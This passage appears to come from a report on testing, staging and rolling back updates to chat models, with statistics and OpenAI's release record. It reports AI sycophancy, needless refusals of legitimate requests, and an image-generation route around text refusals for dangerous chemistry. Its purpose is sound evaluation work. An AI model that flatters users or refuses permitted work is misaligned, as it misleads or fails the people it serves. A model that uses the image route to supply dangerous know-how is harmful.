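| Wrong use of the image tool | Requests that want a picture openly, indirectly or not at all | Previous product | Missed or unwanted pictures rise by more than 1 point |
| Faults in the combination | All of the above on the finished product | Previous product, and versions with one change left out | The finished product fails where the separate parts passed |

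OpenAI's system card for the August 2026 update includes a useful example of accuracy testing. OpenAI used three sets of prompts: ordinary conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An AI grader with web access measured both the share of claims that were false and the share of replies with at least one error. Using both measures makes it easier to notice when a change in reply length distorts one of them. The improvement varied by prompt set. GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates were over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on the medical, legal and financial questions, the source of the 62% figure in OpenAI's announcement, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets.

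The card calls two models comparable when OpenAI finds no statistically significant difference between them. That alone is a weak reason to launch, because a small test often misses a real difference. If a model's share of wrong answers rose from 5% to 7%, a test with 500 answers from each version would miss the rise about three times in four. A non-inferiority test is stricter because it requires the company to show that any decline is smaller than a limit it chose beforehand. If both versions have a true error rate of 5% and the limit is one percentage point, the company needs about 5,900 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of passing.

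Testing for sycophancy requires long conversations, because a model may correct a user once and give in after the fifth objection. OpenAI already tests replies on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with a simulated user who reacts to what the model writes. It reports the share of replies that follow its rules, which can make a long conversation look safer than it is. If 98% of replies are acceptable and each is independent, a 40-reply conversation has a 45% chance of containing no bad replies. Bad replies probably cluster in the same conversations, which would make the chance of a conversation with none higher, but OpenAI should still count bad conversations as well as bad replies.

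When a simulated user reacts to the model's replies, the old and new versions end up in different conversations. If the new model flatters the user early on, the user may grow more insistent, and the model then has to answer harder messages. The company could add scripted conversations in which both versions receive the same messages. Some of the user's claims should be correct, because otherwise a model that always contradicted the user would pass.

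### Refusals and pictures

A test of refusals needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model can get better at handling harmful requests while also refusing more legitimate ones. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that GPT-6.2 was harder to jailbreak but refused legitimate requests slightly more often in a test of difficult prompts. It also did better than GPT-6 Sol on harmful requests that combined text with a picture, apart from a small drop on extremism. In difficult conversations with teenagers, GPT-6.2 followed OpenAI's safety rules 91–94% of the time, up from 77–80%, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2*.

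Needless refusals matter to users. When GPT-5.2 came out, the technology newsletter Platformer observed that such refusals seemed to have upset people in Sam Altman's recent question-and-answer sessions more than safety concerns had.

Adding image generation creates a way around refusals. Suppose a chat model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous substance, and the user then asks for a labelled poster of a chemist's workbench. The chat model may treat this as a harmless request for a picture, and the image generator may fill in the labels using information learned in training. The image section of OpenAI's August card covers pictures that users upload, so it doesn't test this workaround.

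The company can find such gaps by making each request once for text and once for a picture, and by asking for the picture again after the model has refused in writing. It should then have an expert check whether the picture contains anything useful to an attacker. If a model declines to describe a battle wound but draws one tastefully, that inconsistency is no reason to stop a launch.

The image tool can also fail in ways that don't affect safety. In May 2025, for example, ChatGPT sometimes failed to call it. "Show me a Roman kitchen" is probably a request for a picture, "draw up a budget" is not, and "paint me a picture of Roman life" could mean an image or a written description. GPT-6 made deciding when to use the tool harder by adding diagrams that ChatGPT builds in the reply itself.

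The acceptable rate of unwanted pictures needs to be low because most messages don't ask for a picture. Suppose that 5 in 100 messages ask for a picture and the model draws one every time. If it also draws one for 2% of the other 95, it draws about two unwanted pictures for every five wanted ones, so more than a quarter of its pictures are unwanted. A friendlier model that tends to offer extras could easily reach this rate.

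### Testing the parts and the finished product

Testing the parts of an update separately helps the company find the cause of a problem. Without those tests, it may learn that the update flatters people but not whether to remove the new tone or the new reward signal. Testing the finished product shows what users will get and can catch problems caused by interactions between the parts.

One part of a product can also have a weakness that the other parts hide. OpenAI tests its chat models for forbidden content without ChatGPT's filters. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's results on gore and sexual content differed significantly from its predecessor's, apparently for the worse, since OpenAI pointed to an additional filter for graphic sexual content. With the filter on, users might never notice the weakness. But if OpenAI later replaced the filter without knowing about the weakness, the problem could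 appear in an update that did not change the model. Anthropic had a similar problem in August 2025, when removing a workaround exposed an older fault.

Testing should also cover different reasoning settings. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest. Running safety tests at low settings makes sense because Kaplan found that the effects of harmful training in a small model showed up mainly when reasoning was off. But the same update gave paying users a slider for reasoning effort. A model that reasons for longer may search more, call more tools and write longer replies, so the company should repeat at least a sample of the safety tests at the higher settings.

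The final test should use the exact product the company will release, with its system prompt, memory, filters and image tool. If someone edits the system prompt the night before launch, the company needs to rerun the tests, or at least those for tone, refusals and tool use.

### The previous version as a yardstick

A fixed pass mark can hide a serious decline. Suppose the company requires safe replies to at least 90% of hard prompts. The old version scores 97% and the new one 92%. Both pass, but the share of unsafe replies has risen from 3% to 8%.

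A pass mark is also hard to choose when the test is deliberately difficult. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A fall from 93% to 85% on such a test is much more informative than a score of 85% alone.

Comparing the two versions question by question reveals more than comparing their totals. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 880. If the company treats these as unrelated samples, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But if the new version got 60 questions wrong that the old one had right, and 40 right that the old one had wrong, only those 100 questions matter for the comparison, and the net loss of 20 is about 2 standard errors (20 ÷ √100). The company can also read the 60 new failures to look for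 problems the totals don't show. If most of them concern drug doses, for example, it has a reason to stop the update.

A company that compares each release only with the one before it could miss small losses that add up over several updates. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 53.3 on HealthBench in August 2026, after OpenAI's adjustment for length. Two updates later, on 29 October, GPT-6 Luna scored 48.2, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). Neither drop was large, but together they came to about five points in less than three months. The August score comes from a different card, so a change in grading could explain part of the fall. Luna's factual error rates also improved over the same period.

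The previous version may also have been faulty. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back to a model that Altman already considered too sycophantic. A new version could have been less sycophantic than that model and still flattered people too much. The company therefore needs to set a minimum score and compare new versions with an older one as well as with the previous one.

### OpenAI's promises of May 2025

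After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI promised to change how it approved and announced updates. Its later documents give a mixed picture.

| Promise | Published record |
| --- | --- |
| Problems with behaviour can block a launch | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 despite a significantly worse score on self-harm |
| Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process | OpenAI mentioned such tests in August 2025, but its August 2026 card gives no sycophancy score in its sections on safety, robustness, health and hallucinations |
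| An opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | The model release notes up to August 2026 mention none |
| More weight for expert testers | More than 170 mental health experts helped with an October 2025 update, but the release notes don't report testers' verdicts |
| Known limitations in notes on small updates | A voice update in June 2025 has them, while the 2026 notes on tone do not |

OpenAI had promised to block launches based on indirect measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 was close to the situation that promise described. Simulated conversations showed a decline, the trial with real users did not, and OpenAI launched the model.

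This was still a better decision than the one in April 2025. OpenAI had looked for bad replies in the trial, whereas the April A/B test had measured whether people liked the model. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, so a lower score with them doesn't necessarily mean more harm in ordinary use. But bad replies about self-harm are rare, so a trial can miss an increase. Suppose each version gave 20,000 replies about self-harm and 20 of the old version's were bad. If the new version gave bad replies a quarter more often, it would give about 25, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. The card does not give the size of the trial, so readers can't judge how reassuring the result was.

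OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy, and in its system card for GPT-5 it claimed significant advances in reducing it. When it then made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases such as "good question", it said internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. The April update lacked this kind of check. OpenAI has been less willing to publish the results than to run the tests. When it set out to make GPT-6 Luna less flattering in October 2026, it published the losses in accuracy but no comparison of flattery.

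Anthropic has published figures of this kind. An online fact-check, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), cites its report that the Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic measured this with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds test conversations with another. The percentages would be more useful with the original rates, since a fall of 80% could mean from 50% to 10% or from 1% to 0.2%. Even so, they show customers the direction of a change, which OpenAI's October documents leave out. Mowshowitz writes more broadly, in his review of the GPT-5.6 system card, that Anthropic's cards contain many things that OpenAI's lack.

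The limited preview of GPT-5.6 comes closest to the alpha phase that OpenAI promised. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced it on 26 June, 13 days before Sol reached paying ChatGPT users. But OpenAI had promised to let interested users try an update and send feedback, and this was a preview of a new family of models. OpenAI may run trials of updates without announcing them, and it promised them only "in some cases", so it has not clearly broken its promise.

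The June 2025 voice update shows that OpenAI could keep the promise about limitations. OpenAI wrote in its note that the new voice sounded more natural but might occasionally vary in tone and pitch, and that it still sometimes produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. A user who heard what sounded like an advert during a conversation could learn from the note that this was a known fault.

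OpenAI also publishes more about its safety testing than it used to. In May 2025 it said that it described this testing publicly for big launches. By November 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed a separate addendum for the small Luna update of 29 October, as well as documents for the GPT-6 chat models and Images 2.6. Readers who know to check that page can now learn about regressions that the release notes omit.

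### Legal duties to document an update

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially", so a company has some freedom to decide that a change of tone doesn't count.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers smaller changes. Signatories agree to keep technical documentation current, including for updated versions of the same model. For the most powerful models, they must also revise their risk report if a change seriously weakens the argument that the risks are acceptable. Further post-training or access to new tools could do this, so a new image tool is more likely to require a revised report than a style change such as fewer emojis.

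EU law separately requires a public summary of a model's training data. *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), an assessment by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, examined that model's summary on 4 August. OpenAI had last updated the summary on 23 July. Two days after the assessment, OpenAI released a different version of Luna for chat, so the assessment does not show whether the summary also covers that version.

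### Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

Even a thorough test plan will miss something, because users do things that testers don't think of. A staged rollout gives the update to a small group first and enlarges the group only if nothing goes wrong. This limits harm and allows a fair comparison of the two versions. If 1% of users, chosen at random, have the new version while everyone else has the old one, a news event or a server fault should affect both groups alike.

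OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in stages. The Sol and Astra versions reached developers and users of Work and Codex on 17 November 2026. A version for ordinary chat began reaching paying subscribers on 23 November, and administrators could choose whether their company's accounts got it. Free users stayed on GPT-6 Luna. Mynavi News reported that GPT-6 remained in the menu, so subscribers who disliked the new version could switch back.

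This release order protected most users from early faults, but it was a limited test. OpenAI had tuned the chat version separately for everyday conversation, so six days of use by programmers could reveal little about how it conversed. Subscribers also differ from free users, so a problem that mainly affects teenagers asking for homework help might hardly appear among business customers.

After launch, the company should watch for each failure in the plan. It can count refusals, content flags, calls to the image tool, repeated questions and thumbs-down ratings, and compare them between the groups. It also needs people or a separate model to read a sample of conversations, with privacy protections, because users rarely complain about flattery that pleases them and the counts alone would probably miss it.

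The o4-mini rollback of June 2025 shows how monitoring can work. When content flags rose after an update meant to improve the length of replies, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version without waiting for a public outcry like the one in April. OpenAI explained the purpose of the update and the reason for withdrawing it in its release note.

The note doesn't explain the link between length and flags, or whether the replies became longer or shorter. If they became longer, a classifier had more text to flag in each reply. Suppose it flags one passage in 10,000. A reply with ten passages then has about a 0.1% chance of a flag, and one with 20 has about a 0.2% chance, even though its passages are no worse. The retraining could also have weakened the model's refusals. OpenAI could have distinguished these explanations by counting flags per word as well as per reply, and by running the old and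 new snapshots on the same flagged prompts. It was right to roll back first, because users were at risk while it investigated.

The o4-mini update had one stated aim and still produced a side effect, so monitoring is still necessary when changes are released separately. But OpenAI lost little by withdrawing that update, whereas the April 2025 rollback also removed other changes to GPT-4o.

A rollback may not undo everything. The April update changed when ChatGPT saved memories about its users, and restoring the old weights would not by itself delete memories the new version had saved. The flattering replies also remained in users' conversations, and the restored model would use them as context if a user continued one. Before launch, a company should decide how it will handle these memories and conversations, keep the old version ready to run, and name the person who can order a rollback at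 any hour.

### What firms that build on a model can do

A firm that uses a model in its own product can avoid some surprises by pinning a version, which means choosing a dated snapshot instead of a name such as chatgpt-4o-latest, which the provider can point to a newer model. Pinning keeps the weights the same, but the provider can still change the servers or retire the snapshot. The firm will eventually have to switch to another version, and it needs its own tests to decide when.

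*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that the firm first write production contracts, which are measurable rules for what the model must do in the firm's product. The firm then groups its regression tests by risk, so that a gain in one area can't hide a loss in another. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contracts and holds back the new version for review if any group fails.

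For example, they suggest that over 95% of the database programs a coding assistant writes should pass their tests, all structured data should have the correct format, and no program should have a security flaw. An overall score of 98% would not be enough if the failures included a security flaw in the login page.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, but structured data often changed. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of the required Python. Either change could break a program that relied on the answer, even if a person would find it readable.

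The trial was small and relied on manual checks, and some of its comparisons were between models of different sizes, not successive versions. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suggest that Anthropic may have changed its infrastructure, but identical prompts also gave different results within their own repeated runs, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

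They acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition. A 100% pass mark is especially awkward for a model whose answers are partly random. If the model gets the format right 99.9% of the time, a test with 1,000 answers has about a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. A perfect score is likely on a test with only 125 answers, but that score is also compatible with a real failure rate of up to about 2.4%. A firm that needs perfect formatting should use ordinary software to check every answer and request a new one when the format is wrong.

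Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple number for comparing two versions. The firm sorts each response into an outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. It then calculates

D = number of requests whose outcome changed ÷ number of requests tested

Suppose a shop tests 1,000 customer messages. The new version answers 30 that the old one declined and declines 10 that the old one answered. The share of declined messages falls by only 2 percentage points, but the outcome changes for 4% of messages, so the shop has 40 to read. Some of the changes may be improvements. The shop should also run the old version twice on the same messages, because if 3% of outcomes change without any update, most of the 4% could be chance.

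As Abbas and colleagues note, D misses changes in the content of an answer. If the old version gave customers the correct deadline for returns and the new one gives the wrong deadline, the outcome counts as unchanged because both versions answered. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o could have scored close to zero on this measure, since it responded to people's bad ideas about as often as before but now praised them. The firm therefore needs to score the content of answers too. *RADE* is a theoretical proposal and has not yet shown how well D predicts problems in practice.

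### Releasing one change at a time

These tests would be easier to interpret if companies made one change at a time. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant had a narrow purpose, to improve replies to people in distress. OpenAI could compare it directly with the 15 August version, and reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. It could also have withdrawn the update without removing unrelated improvements, such as better maths. If the update had also introduced an unpopular tone, OpenAI might have had to keep the tone or lose the safety improvement.

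Some combinations are also unnecessary. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant a new style with fewer overly long replies. On the same day, it removed canvas, a separate panel for editing documents and code, from the current models. A novelist who found it harder to work on a chapter that week might have blamed the shorter replies, the missing panel or both. OpenAI could have kept canvas for another month while people got used to the new style.

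But separate releases take more work and delay some improvements. Three updates need three rounds of final tests, three rollouts and three periods of monitoring. Users and firms that build on the model have to adjust three times. If each change needs two weeks of observation, the last one reaches users a month later than it would have in a single release. That delay is a real loss if the last change makes medical answers more accurate.

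Separate releases don't prevent interactions either. In the invented example in the previous section, the new tone and image generation did most of their harm in combination. Whichever the company released first would raise the rate of bad behaviour by only one or two percentage points, and the second would then raise it to 13%. People would blame the second release even though the harm depended on both, but the company would at least know which release to withdraw.

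The best policy probably depends on how easily the changes can be separated. A company can usually release a new interface, system prompt or standalone image model separately, and should do so unless the parts depend on each other. When the changes are in the same weights, it makes more sense to test the variants internally and release one model. The company should also avoid combining an urgent safety fix with a change it may want to withdraw.
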